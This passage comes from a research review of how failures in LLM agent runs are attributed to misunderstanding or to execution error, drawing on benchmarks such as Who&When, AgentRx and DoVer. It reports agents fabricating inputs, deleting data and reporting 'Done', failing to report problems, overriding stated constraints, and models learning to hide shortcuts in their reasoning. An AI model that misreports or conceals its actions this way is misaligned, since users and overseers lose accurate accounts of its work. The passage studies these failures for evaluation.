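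The agent undid its trial deletion, so under AgentRx's rule it recovered from step 2. But the three buyers still lost their newsletter, so step 2 contributed to the failure. A strict annotator might decide that undoing the deletion was not a recovery and choose step 2 under AgentRx's rule as well.

If the agent had corrected only step 2, the run would still have failed because it would have deleted the buyers it missed at step 4, and correcting only step 4 would have left the three without a newsletter. If the agent had read the check properly at step 7, it would have found both problems while it could still fix them.

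The same run therefore counts towards the broad share of misunderstandings under the Villanova rule but not under AgentRx's or Who&When's. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes every error that contributed to the failure and that the agent never corrected, which here would be steps 4 and 7.

### How well annotators can apply the rules

Who&When's rule is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by "decisive", but it is hard to apply from a trace because the annotator has to imagine how the run would have gone after a correction. Yeh and colleagues point out that annotators have no perfect replacement for the faulty action and can't regenerate the run from the corrected step, and that many failures come from several errors together. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault whose effects also reached the failure in 34 of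 their 95 failed runs. If either of two faults is enough to make a run fail, the run still fails when only one is corrected, so the rule may not identify any decisive error.

Who&When's annotators worked in three rounds and were uncertain about 15–30% of their labels. In practice they chose the "most severe" mistake, which may not be the earliest one or the one whose correction would have helped.

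Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the labels and judged 14 uncertain. In nine of the 14 runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own errors. In five, two agents shared the blame. One orchestrator (the agent that directs the others) told the web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

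Researchers also change the rule's wording as they reuse it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest one whose error "ultimately causes" the failure and leaves out the test of correcting it. In the shop example, that wording points to step 2 instead of step 7. *HPFA* (2026) keeps the correction test and prefers the earliest qualifying step, treating later repairable steps as its consequences. But its definition requires only that some replacement for a step could lead to success. Read literally, that could make step 1 the root cause even though nothing went wrong there, since an agent that began by planning a thorough final check might have succeeded.

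AgentRx's rule requires less speculation, because a trace usually shows whether an agent recovered. All 44 of AgentRx's Magentic-One runs came from Who&When, so two teams labelled the same runs under different rules. They chose the same step in only 16 of the runs.

Some of that gap must be ordinary disagreement between annotators, but in one run the rules lead to different answers. Who&When marks step 3 as the deciding error, because the browsing agent could not reliably open the documents it needed. Barke and colleagues note that the orchestrator worked around this by giving the job to a file-reading agent. They choose step 33, where the file-reading agent tried to open the document at a path it had made up, although it had saved it somewhere else.

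They had labelled the browsing agent's earlier failures as breaches of instructions, which count towards the broad share, and the made-up path as invented information, which is an execution error. If they had chosen one of the earlier failures as the deciding error, the run would have counted towards the broad share instead.

Choosing the deciding error matters less in short runs. In Flash, where runs have a median of three steps, the annotators found 55 failures in 42 runs, so most runs had only one candidate.

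Annotators may also disagree about whether a step is an error at all. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that helped cause the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, for instance, while another accepts an attempt to write code. The researchers wanted to see the experts' different perspectives and gave them no guidance on such matters, so annotators with agreed rules would probably agree more often. The researchers conclude that a failure often has several valid explanations.

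*ReCast (2026)* had three language models name the root-cause step in each of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs (51%), and people settled the 384 with no majority.

Counting every error avoids having to choose the one that decided the run, but it includes errors that did no harm, as MAST's labels on successful runs showed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally (2026)* applied the same labels to a different agent and found that one of the models it tested repeated steps in more than half of its successful runs and more than half of its failed ones.

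### Where the faults began in 95 failed runs

The Villanova study is the best demonstration so far that the symptom of a failure is a poor guide to its origin. Wang and colleagues took 88 failed runs from Who&When and seven from the traces behind MAST. For each run, Claude read the whole trace, recorded where the fault entered and how it carried through to the end of the run, and assigned MAST's symptom labels.

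"Disobeying the task specification" was the most common symptom, present in 49 of the 95 runs. The origins look quite different.

| How the fault began | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision, although the agent had adequate information | 40 |
| Fabricated fact, result or input | 25 |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 |
| Faulty coordination between agents | 8 |
| Faulty tool or interface | 7 |
| Defective brief | 4 |
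| Problem in an external system | 1 |

Only four of the 95 runs began with a defective brief. Of the 49 runs with the "disobeying" symptom, 23 began with a wrong decision and 15 with a fabrication. An agent that fabricates something, such as by passing the placeholder `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to a tool in place of a real key, may still know what the user wants.

Misunderstanding may have caused more than 4% of the failures, because the annotator could use the "defective brief" label only if the brief itself was at fault and the agent could not have known. An agent that misread a sound brief would fall under wrong decisions, or perhaps under misread observations. Those two classes contain 50 runs, and the published labels do not show in how many of them the agent misunderstood the task.

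A second count, which groups errors by stage instead of by kind, comes closer to measuring misunderstanding. In 13 runs, the error occurred while the system was taking in the task. In ten of those, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the question, so the agents who did the work never saw what the user had asked. Whether the manager misunderstood the question or copied it badly, the user would see a misread goal, because the system worked on something else. All ten were among the 59 runs of one system, CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team for each task. A single agent has no manager to garble its instructions, so the rate should not be applied to single agents.

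These ten runs also make the "defective brief" label ambiguous. Only eight runs in the whole sample have a coordination fault as their origin, so at least two of the ten must have another label. "Defective brief" is a likely one, since a team that receives a garbled question can't know it is garbled. If so, some of the four defective briefs were the manager's fault, not the user's.

Wang and colleagues then compared the origins they had identified with the human labels in Who&When. The two matched in 40 of the 88 runs. The origin came earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. When it came earlier, the agents' plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the step that people had labelled decisive acted on it. In most of the 11 later cases, the agents had fixed the error that people had labelled, and a different error caused the run to fail.

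The direction of that gap affects the share of failures counted as misunderstandings. An agent that misreads a request often shows it in its first plan. A rule that favours the later step, where the agent acts on the plan, makes it easier to overlook the misreading and record a bad search or a wrong click instead.

All of these results depend on the judgement of one language model. Wang and colleagues do not report how often it agreed with human annotators on the origins, and they expect that a human check would change some of the labels for how a fault began, the hardest part of the work. The model rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records. The comparison with Who&When is a partial check at best, since the human labels are also uncertain. The finding that one symptom can have many origins would probably hold even if many labels changed, but the figure of four defective briefs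 is less secure.

### Crashes recorded as agent errors

Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw Magentic-One runs in Who&When end the same way. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, which stopped the run, and the experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A plain text search of all 184 traces, which does not depend on the language model's judgement, found the crash in 26 of the 58 hand-built runs and in none of the 126 automatically generated ones.

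The script supplied an answer in 25 of the 26 cases. Who&When attributes four of those failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent, usually the one browsing the web.

Some of those labels may be right. The Villanova annotator read about 16 of the crashed runs in full and traced every one to a fault before the crash. An agent that had been stuck in a loop for forty steps may well have failed even without the crash. But nobody can tell from the trace whether it would have recovered, and under AgentRx's rule, every error still unresolved at the crash counts as one the agent never recovered from. "Undetermined" is a fairer label for such a run unless the earlier error had already done irreversible damage.

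AgentRx's own figures probably have the same problem. Barke and colleagues drew their 44 Magentic-One runs at random from the 58 in Who&When, so at least 12 of the 44 must have crashed in this way, and the most likely number is about 20. But only ten of the 44 are labeled as blocked access or system failure. The Magentic-One shares given earlier therefore include at least two crashed runs, and probably ten or more, as agent errors.

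Simple filters can miss these crashes. *ReCast* removed traces without a usable answer before labelling, but the script's substitute answers could pass that test. Zhao and colleagues set aside 1,197 of a planned 5,040 coding runs because they ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure or scaffold problems. Excluding so many runs is unsafe if agents caused the abnormal endings, for example by starting a command that never returned.

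Judges can also make the opposite mistake. *Verifying the Verifiers* found that weaker model judges tend to blame agent failures on defects in the task, and construct plausible defences of the agent. Such a judge would overcount specification gaps.

### Rules for a new count

Anyone who counts misunderstandings should publish the exact rule for choosing the decisive error, with a worked example, because "root cause" could mean any step in the shop run. AgentRx's rule is the most practical for annotators who have only the trace. It also helps to record where the fault began, if that was an earlier step, so that readers can see how much the share of misunderstandings depends on which step is chosen.

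Annotators need to record a failure's symptom separately from its cause. In the Villanova runs, the symptom "incorrect verification" appeared 44 times. The cause was a wrong decision in 16 cases, a fabrication in 16, a coordination fault in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two. Zhao and colleagues labelled what triggered each decisive error, not its symptom. In half of their failed runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came at a median of step 16. An annotator who starts from the visible sign and reads back only a few steps will often miss the cause.

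Anyone assigning causes to failures should first search the raw logs for provider errors and for answers that no agent wrote, and remove these infrastructure failures. The report should give both the number removed and the number that remain. In the hand-built half of Who&When, this would remove 26 of the 58 runs and leave 32, so any share calculated from all 58 would have a denominator nearly twice as large.

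## Telling a misreading from poor execution in the trace

After choosing which error to examine in a failed run, annotators must decide whether the agent misread the task at that point or carried it out badly. The published labelling schemes contain most of the rules for this decision, and the rules reduce to five questions, best asked in order.

1. Was the requirement in the text the agent could see at that step? The evidence is whatever reached the model before the error: messages, files and tool results. An agent cannot misread a requirement that nobody gave it.
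2. Did the agent restate the goal or write a plan, and does it match the request? A restatement that departs from the request is the best evidence of a misread goal.
3. Do the agent's actions serve that goal? An agent that states the right goal and works towards it, but gets a wrong result, has made an execution error.
4. If the agent broke a constraint, what had happened to the constraint by then? It may have dropped out of a summary or a handoff between agents, the agent may never have mentioned it, or the agent may have acknowledged it and gone ahead anyway.
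5. Would a careful person have read the request as the agent did? If so, the failure is a specification gap.

The question about the careful person comes last because it arises only when the agent's reading is visible and differs from what the user wanted. If the trace doesn't show how the agent read the task, the failure is undetermined.

### What the agent could see

Annotators usually know the expected answer or have read the user's complaint, and a request looks clearer to someone who already knows what the user meant. To guard against this in LiveGeo, Zhou and colleagues gave their labelling models the expected answer separately from the agent's prompts, tools and recorded actions. The models had to distinguish what the agent observed, what it could have looked up, and what only a later analyst could know.

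Suppose a user decides to move a dinner from seven o'clock to eight while the agent is working. If the user sent a message about the change and the agent opened it but still booked for seven, annotators can then ask how the agent read it. If the agent never opened the message, it missed an instruction it could have read, and whether that counts as a misunderstanding depends on the definition. If the user told nobody about the change, the instructions were incomplete.

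The saved log can be a poor guide to what the agent could see. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shop and search on simulated websites while receiving video from a camera the user wears. In one condition, the agents had to describe older video before the software removed the footage. By the last step, at least one of those descriptions was missing in 36 of 47 runs with DeepSeek's model and in 41 of 47 with Kimi's. Annotators who watched the full video would overestimate the information those agents had. The safest record is the exact input that the software sent to the model at the step in question.

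### Goals and plans

Barke and colleagues separate a misread task from a disobeyed instruction by asking whether the agent's plan was correct. Their checklist, reprinted in full in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026), turns this into yes/no questions. For an adherence failure, annotators confirm that the agent was pursuing the user's goal, had all the information it needed, and skipped, reordered or added a step. For an intent–plan misalignment, they confirm that the plan or the actions served a different goal or violated an important constraint, and that neither missing information nor a tool error was the main explanation.

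The paper is less clear about misalignment than the checklist is. Its definition requires the agent to misinterpret the user's goal or constraints, but another passage describes an agent that "forms the wrong plan from the correct intent". Taken literally, that passage includes an agent that knew what the user wanted but chose a poor way to get it, which is an execution error. This may be why the repeated attempts to get information by email counted as misalignment in the Magentic-One run. It is safer to ask separately whether the plan was meant to achieve what the user asked for and whether it would work, and to treat only a failure on the first question as evidence of a misreading.

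A checklist alone does not seem to be enough, at least for a model judge. AgentRx also uses software to derive rules from the tool descriptions, the operator's policy and the run so far, check each step against them, and log every violation with its evidence. In the later version of the benchmark, misalignment was the decisive error in six of the 39 retail runs, and the judge labelled each run three times. It recognised the misalignment in 1 of the 18 attempts with the checklist alone and in 11 when it also had the log.

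Barke and colleagues explain that the judge without the log used adherence failure as a catch-all. A count based on its labels would put misread goals in the broken-constraint category and make the narrow share too low. Under-specified requests accounted for 13 of the 39 runs, and the judge never recognised one, with or without the log.

Raj and colleagues require the judge to support each candidate error with two exact quotations, one of the bad action and one of the text it contradicts. Human annotators could usefully do the same, because the source of the contradicted line narrows down the type of error. If the line comes from a tool result, the agent probably misread its surroundings. If it comes from the user's request, the agent misread, lost or disregarded part of the task. If annotators cannot find such a line, they should suspect a specification gap or a preference of their own that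 the user never expressed.

### Reading the goal from the actions

Many traces contain no plan, so it helps to have rules based on behaviour. Chen and colleagues define each of their failure categories by something an annotator can observe.

| Category | What annotators look for | Nearest of the five categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent acts on a visual detail that earlier video contradicts | Execution error |
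| Intent | The agent settles on one meaning of an unclear reference, or follows a requirement the user has since replaced | Specification gap or misread goal |
| Linking | The agent picks an item that conflicts with the current request, or rejects one that fits | Misread goal or execution error |
| State control | An action is invalid or fails, or the agent finds the right target but does not put it into effect on the website | Execution error |
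| Verification | The agent spoils the result while finishing, for example by undoing correct work | Execution error |

An agent's actions are sometimes enough to reveal a misreading. In one run, an agent was choosing mixing bowls when the user added that the body had to be glass, and the agent switched to kettles. Annotators can tell without a written plan that it applied the new requirement to the wrong object. In another run, an agent had saved a lesson on ironing a T-shirt to a playlist when the user asked for a tutorial on operating the iron. The agent found a suitable tutorial but left the old lesson in the playlist. It may have neglected to remove the lesson, or it may have taken the new request as an addition to the old one, and the actions alone do not show which.

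The "intent" category is too narrow for counting misreadings. It covers unclear references and outdated requirements, so an agent that misreads a clear, current request is counted under "linking". In the condition with explicit written instructions and no video, the researchers labelled 82 failures by four models (a fifth, much smaller model failed every task). They put 74 under "linking" and none under "intent". This result could appear whether agents misread explicit requests rarely or often.

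### What happened to a broken constraint

The evidence is clearest when the agent can no longer see a constraint, because annotators can compare the user's words with the summary or message that replaced them. Summaries can also distort information, so annotators should read them closely. In one EgoUseBench run, the agent's summary recorded dark green leaves where the video showed peas going into a jug. The agent kept searching for spinach and saved neither of the two recipes the user wanted. When the same model had the full video history, it switched to peas and saved both.

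An agent that acknowledges a constraint and then violates it has at least noticed the constraint. Tang and colleagues have a cause label for one common version of this failure, in which the agent's usual habits override a stated preference. For example, the agent might add checks to a script the developer wanted kept minimal.

An agent that never mentions a constraint may have overlooked it or silently ignored it, and the same ambiguity applies to ANCHOR's "not perceived" label. Annotators should therefore write "never mentioned" rather than "not noticed". The constraint counts as broken in every case, but recording what the trace shows about it lets readers estimate how many failures were misreadings.

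Tang and colleagues also grade the evidence for each cause. Evidence is "direct" if a quotation shows the cause, such as the agent announcing that it will skip a step. It is "contextual" if a reasonable reader could infer the cause from the conversation, for example when late work contradicts an early instruction. It is "speculative" if the cause depends on assumptions about the agent's training or internal state, and the labelling model should then prefer "cannot determine". About 94% of the "instruction-following failure" labels rest on direct evidence, but that evidence shows only that the agent disobeyed, not why.

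### Would a careful person have read it the same way?

Under the AgentRx checklist, a request is under-specified if annotators can name a specific missing fact, such as a date or an account number, and confirm that it appears nowhere in the evidence up to that step. This works well for missing facts but less well for ambiguous words, where nothing is missing but two readings are possible. For those, Chen and colleagues count a reference as unresolved if at least two plausible meanings would lead to different choices.

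Researchers applied this test to 78 successful runs on tasks designed to need clarification. The agent made its choice while the request was still ambiguous in 69 of them, and it had received a clarifying answer first in only three. In one task, the user asked for the candy right next to a blue bag, which had a different candy on each side. One agent asked which side the user meant and three guessed, but all four chose the correct candy.

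An agent can guess right or wrong when a request leaves something out, so the outcome of a run doesn't show whether the request was clear. Annotators should judge the request before they look at the expected answer or the complaint. Better still, someone who has seen neither can read what the agent had at that step and write down what they would do. Chen and colleagues used a similar check when they built their tasks, having a separate coding agent record its own solution before it saw the proposed answers.

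People will still disagree about how much care to expect from an agent. When a request has two possible readings and one is far more likely, an agent that picks the unlikely one has misread the request, even though the wording technically allowed it.

### Four cases

A developer working on a page of trending memes asked the agent, "could we paginate?" The agent said it would add pagination and make the page scrollable, and built a page that loads more memes as the visitor scrolls. The developer then asked how to get to the next page.

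The agent could see the request, its plan repeated the request's key word, and the code matched the plan, so this is not an execution error. No constraint was involved. A careful person might have read "paginate" the same way, because programmers use the word both for fetching data in batches and for splitting a list into pages with buttons, and the quoted exchange doesn't show which the developer meant. The failure is therefore a specification gap, which is also the cause that Tang and colleagues assigned.

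One could reasonably object that a page that scrolls forever has no next page, and so is not what most people mean by pagination. If the site's other lists already had page buttons, the objection would be correct and the failure would count as a misread goal. The developer's question about the next page also removed the ambiguity, so an agent that kept improving the scrolling after that would be misreading the request.

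A developer asked an agent for a minimal database change that would let one column hold empty values. The agent expanded this into a full migration workflow, a set of scripts for recording and applying changes to a database's structure. Tang and colleagues give this as an example of agents rejecting narrow limits on how to do a task.

The agent apparently had the right goal, since the column would accept empty values either way. But it went beyond a limit on how to reach that goal, so the failure counts as a broken constraint. Habit is a plausible explanation, since many software projects make every database change through migrations. Tang and colleagues do not quote the session, though, and the reason can't be determined without the agent's own messages.

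The classification depends on the developer's exact words. If the project's standing instructions required migrations, the agent's instructions conflicted, and the failure was a specification gap. If the developer asked for the change but never said to keep it minimal, the agent broke no stated constraint.

Suppose an agent receives LiveGeo's request for a quiet vegetarian café within a ten-minute walk of Oxford Street. It searches with a ten-minute limit but sets the travel mode to driving. The walking distance is part of the goal because it describes the café the user wants. The agent may have misread the request as ten minutes by any means of transport, or it may have meant to search on foot and left the tool on its default setting.

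Suppose a user asks for a café within a ten-minute walk and the agent searches with the travel mode set to driving. If the agent's plan mentions a ten-minute walk, the wrong setting is an execution error. If the agent recommends the café as "ten minutes by car" without acknowledging that this doesn't meet the request, it has probably misread the goal. If it says only that the café is ten minutes away, the cause is unclear. Several searches with the same wrong setting are weaker evidence of a misreading than they look, because the agent may have copied its first search.

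The agent that deleted four hundred addresses from the shop's mailing list and reported "Done" left no plan, restated goal or search to show how it chose them. Comparing the deleted addresses with an earlier copy of the database might help. If the agent spared most of the inactive customers who had bought something this year, it must have known they were exempt, and deleting the others was an execution error. If it deleted all of those customers, it may have ignored the exemption or run a search for recent buyers that returned nothing. If there is no earlier copy, or the comparison fits both explanations, the cause is undetermined.

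Labelling schemes differ in how easily annotators can decline to name a cause. In the version of the AgentRx checklist that Raj and colleagues reprint, the judge should use "inconclusive" sparingly and must name another category when it does, so the label is more for unusual failures than for unexplained ones. LiveGeo's reviewing model always had to pick a cause. The EgoUseBench judge may leave the category blank, and 242 of the 1,505 failures (16%) ended up without a label. Leaving cases blank keeps guesses out of the count, though it makes the results look less complete.

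### Stated reasoning as evidence

A restatement of the goal is most useful when the agent uses its own words and adds detail, because copying the request shows only that the agent received it.

An agent can also state the right plan and then take the wrong action. It might write that it will keep anyone who bought this year, and then delete a telephone customer who ordered in January. The plan shows that the agent noticed the exemption, but the deletion could still come from a faulty search, a decision to skip the telephone orders, or a belief that telephone orders don't count as purchases. To tell which, annotators need the steps between the plan and the deletion, especially any search for recent buyers.

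An agent's written reasoning can also leave out what drove its actions, and training that penalises a model for mentioning its shortcuts can teach it to hide them. If an agent doesn't mention a constraint, annotators should therefore treat that as only weak evidence that it missed the constraint, though a mention is fairly good evidence that the agent registered it.

### Two mistakes by a model extractor

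Tang and colleagues read 100 of the records their language model had extracted from developers' sessions and found two typical kinds of error.

The model judged agents by its own standard of good behaviour. For example, it flagged them for acting without asking or for doing something extra when the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. It also flagged agents for things that depended on context absent from the log. It might report that an agent had never edited a file, although many tools record edits outside the conversation. In other records, the session had ended before the agent could finish, or the claim depended on a project file that the log did not include.

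Of the records that the filtering step rejected, 42% showed the first kind of mistake and 58% the second. Unseen actions alone accounted for 36%. Both mistakes probably inflate the share of failures attributed to misunderstanding, because an action wrongly labeled unwanted suggests that the agent misread the user's intention, and one wrongly labeled missing suggests that it ignored an instruction.

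The extraction prompt told the model to leave out doubtful records, but this general warning did not prevent these mistakes. The filtering prompt worked better because it described eight specific mistakes. When the researchers removed the descriptions and kept only the general criterion, the filter accepted 74% of the records in the test instead of 56%. They checked 30 of the newly accepted records by hand, and 27 were false. Human annotators would probably benefit from the same list, and from checking whether the log would have recorded an action before they write that the agent failed to take it.

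Model judges also tend to stop looking once they have found a plausible cause. Zhou and colleagues use software that prevents the judge from finishing until it has opened every required record. Raj and colleagues prompted judges to challenge their answer and search for evidence they had not yet examined. They tested this on 50 failed runs whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Claude Opus 4.8's score for naming the cause rose from 0.47 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only to 0.48 when it was simply prompted to reconsider. GPT-5.5 improved by the same amount with either prompt. On two sets of much shorter traces, where the first reading had already covered most of the evidence, further rounds often pushed the judges towards a wrong label.

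## Testing a label by running the task again

A label on a finished trace shows that an error was present, but not whether the run would have succeeded without it, however carefully annotators read the trace. To find that out, someone has to run the task again with one thing changed.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how often labels miss the cause of a failure. They resumed a coding agent from many points along each of 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run. They estimated the agent's chance of success at each point from the share of resumed runs that succeeded. If a step caused the failure, that chance should be lower after the step than before it.

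They also had four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, name the first mistake in each run. For 66% of the labels, the chance of success did not fall at the labelled step, and only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the place where it fell most. A human annotator labelled some of the same runs, and five of the ten human labels tested showed no drop. Some measurements used as few as 16 resumed runs on each side of a step, so noise could have hidden a small drop or created one.

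This method can miss misunderstandings that an agent has consistently, because it compares each step with what the agent usually does. Suppose an agent misreads a request in nine runs out of ten. Its chance of success starts at about 10%, so writing down the misread plan can lower that chance by 10 points at most. If the agent misread the request only once in ten runs, the same step would lower the chance by 90 points. Shen and colleagues also studied only tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts, which excludes any task that it misreads every time. To detect a consistent misreading, the tester has to change the request.

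### One request under three conditions

To check whether an agent misunderstood a task, a tester can first rerun it with clearer wording and nothing else changed. If the agent now succeeds, it probably misunderstood the original wording. If it still fails, the tester can add a correct plan, and an agent that fails even with that plan has an execution problem.

Agents vary from run to run, and a failed task may succeed on the second attempt with nothing changed. Each condition therefore needs several runs. Suppose the shop owner's developer makes thirty copies of the database and has the agent do the mailing-list job once on each:

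| Condition | Successes in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Original request: "remove inactive customers from the mailing list, but keep anyone who bought this year" | 2 |
| Clarified request: remove customers marked inactive, except those with any order since 1 January, including telephone orders | 7 |
| Clarified request and a plan: fetch every page of orders, list the buyers, take them off the list of inactive customers, then delete | 8 |

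The gap between 2 and 7 successes supports misunderstanding as a cause. About five of the eight failures with the original wording seem to depend on how the agent interpreted the request. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a gap at least this wide would occur about 7% of the time even if the wording made no difference. With thirty runs per condition and the same success rates, the gap would almost never occur by chance.

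The difference between 7 and 8 means little, because two batches of ten identical runs would often differ by one. If clarifying the request had left the number at 2 and adding the plan had then raised it to 8, the developer could conclude that the agent understood the request but could not work out how to carry it out. The two runs that failed with a clear request and a plan probably failed because of execution errors, provided the plan was right.

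The developer has to add the clarification before the plan because a plan already includes an interpretation of the request. An agent given the plan with the original wording might succeed because the plan made clear what "this year" meant, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the agent had planned badly.

Even a large difference in results between the original and clarified wording does not show whether the agent misread the request or the request left something out. The developer could clarify one phrase at a time to see which one matters, but would still have to judge whether the original was clear.

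A more serious problem is that clearer wording can also make a task easier. The agent learns from the clarified request that telephone orders count and that the database marks inactive customers. An agent that fully understood what the owner wanted might still have failed to discover those facts itself. Some of the five rescued runs may therefore have failed originally because of execution errors that the new wording happened to prevent.

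### Rewording requests that were already clear

ElderBench shows how large this effect can be. Zhan and colleagues had 100 of their older participants' requests rewritten as short instructions that named the action to perform. They checked the rewrites by hand and revised 10% of them to keep the meaning the same. Then they ran AutoGLM and Qwen3-VL-Flash, a general model that reads images and text, on both versions with the same tasks and phone settings.

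| Kind of request | Tasks | AutoGLM: original | AutoGLM: reworded | Qwen3-VL-Flash: original | Qwen3-VL-Flash: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and explicit | 18 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Hesitant or self-correcting | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Indirect | 19 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Ambiguous reference, such as "this" | 13 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Missing details | 38 | 16 | 23 | 10 | 18 |
| All | 100 | 37 | 61 | 23 | 46 |

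Both gains are far too large to be due to chance. Rewording removed a net 24 of AutoGLM's 63 failures (38%) and 23 of Qwen3-VL-Flash's 77 (30%). Based on the hand labels, the share could have been as high as 57.1% for AutoGLM, but those labels covered a different selection of tasks.

But each system also completed four more of the 18 tasks whose requests Zhan and colleagues had already judged clear, a gain of 22 percentage points. On the 82 unclear requests, AutoGLM gained 24 points and Qwen3-VL-Flash gained 23, only one or two points more.

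One explanation is that naming the action gives the agent part of a plan. "Raise the media volume" points to a particular setting, which the agent would otherwise have to work out. Another is that a request can be clear to a person and still confuse a phone agent, in which case the gain on clear requests also came from removing misunderstandings. With only 18 clear requests, each one changes the success rate by almost 6 points, so the true difference between the two groups could be much larger than one or two points. The experiment shows that wording affects success, but it is much weaker evidence that misunderstanding accounts for 30% or 38% of the failures.

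A better control would be a second rewrite that changes the style of each request without adding information or naming a new action. If that version also raised success, the tester could subtract its gain from the first rewrite's.

### Taking details out and giving them back

Two studies of coding agents start from complete requests and remove details. Both use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests for Python projects. Human annotators had judged these requests complete enough to solve, and tests check each solution.

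*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents under three conditions. In the first, agents received the full original report. In the second, they received only a summary written by GPT-4o, which was instructed to make it too abstract for an agent to solve the problem. In the third, they received the same summary but had to question a simulated user who had the full report, because agents almost never asked questions when they didn't have to.

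All six models solved more problems when they could ask questions than when they had only the summary, with gains of up to 74%. When they could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

Missing information clearly caused many of the failures on the truncated reports. The failures that remained after the agents asked questions are harder to assign to a cause. An agent may have asked the wrong questions and still lacked something it needed, or it may have received good answers and used them badly. DeepSeek-V2 tended to waste its questions on details of the code that a user would not know.

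This experiment has a similar confound, because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing and would name them if asked. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems in which it obtained file names and 38% of the others. It asked for them in only 9% of cases, so these may have been unusual problems. Still, a file name shows the agent where to work without helping it understand the request. The full reports also included the developers' own discussion of the problem, which gave the agent extra help.

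A model can also succeed on a truncated report because of what it learned in training. The original reports are public, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that some models had seen them in training. In one case, Qwen 3 Coder had to change how a program interprets two-digit years and guessed the missing details from its knowledge of technical standards. Such successes make missing information look less harmful than it would be on a private project.

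King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, gave agents a vague opening request and a simulated user who knew the full report but not the solution or the files to change. On 50 of the problems, they also ran a version in which every question got the reply that the user was not available. The last column shows how many of the failures in that version, on net, went away when the user answered.

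| Model | Solved with answers | Solved without answers | Failures removed by answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| GPT-5 | 29 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 19 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Devstral 2 Small | 21 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 5 of 34 (15%) |

Every model received the same vague request, but the answers removed anywhere from 15% to 47% of failures. Weaker coding models fail for other reasons even when they know what the user wants, so clarifying the request fixes fewer of their runs. The share therefore applies only to the agent and requests tested. The differences of five or six problems for the last two models may also be partly due to chance.

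GPT-5's smaller gain has a different explanation in at least one case. GPT-5 sent the user a long list of questions, and the user answered only two. It did not ask again how the program should treat improper input, and it wrote code that ignored such input when the user wanted an error. The run failed because GPT-5 did not know what the user wanted, even though the user was available to tell it. Counting every failure that remains after the user answers questions as an execution error would misclassify this one.

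Neither study measures how often real requests lack details, because the researchers removed the details on purpose. King and Flanigan cite an earlier annotation of the larger SWE-bench collection, the source of the 500 problems, in which annotators judged 39% of the reports too vague to tell what a successful solution would be. To find the share of failures caused by misunderstanding in ordinary use, a tester would have to take requests as users wrote them, clarify them, and run the tasks again.

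### Editing the plan in mid-run

Rewording the request tests it as a whole. To test whether a particular step caused a failure, the tester has to go back to that step, change it and let the agent continue.

DoVer, whose review of the Who&When labels found half of them uncertain, automates this test. A language model splits a failed run into separate attempts and proposes a faulty step in each. It then rewrites the plan or the coordinating agent's instruction to another agent, and the system resumes from a saved copy of its state at that point. DoVer resumed the run three times for each edit and counted the blamed error as confirmed if at least two runs succeeded.

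They tested 234 such edits on Magentic-One. The results confirmed 49 of the blamed errors (21%) and partly confirmed another 16 (7%), where the edit brought the team closer to the answer without reaching it. The results refuted 46 (20%), where the agents followed the edited instruction but got no further. The other 123 (53%) were inconclusive, mostly because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction.

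In one refuted case, the model had attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, but the agent had already opened that file. After the edit added an instruction to open the file, the agent opened it and the run failed again. Someone who had only read the trace might well have kept the original label.

Some of the inconclusive cases help identify execution problems. In one, the edited instruction was to jump to the end of an article and look for a link to a paper. The browsing agent had no tool for jumping to the end, scrolled down one screen, and never reached the link. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and fixed the handling of PDF files, this case and two others succeeded with edited instructions alone. The edited instruction had been right but the agent could not follow it, so this was an execution problem, or strictly a missing tool.

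The 21% may overstate how often the blame was correct. A resumed run may succeed by luck, which could be tested by resuming from the same point with no edit. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods in which the agents criticise their final answer and try again. Those methods rescued none of 26 failed cases, but this does not show how often an unedited run would recover. A better plan can also help the agents avoid an error without correcting it. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failed task, so a successful edit does not identify a single cause. Their edits changed messages between agents but left the user's request alone, so the results do not show what share of failures came from misunderstanding the task.

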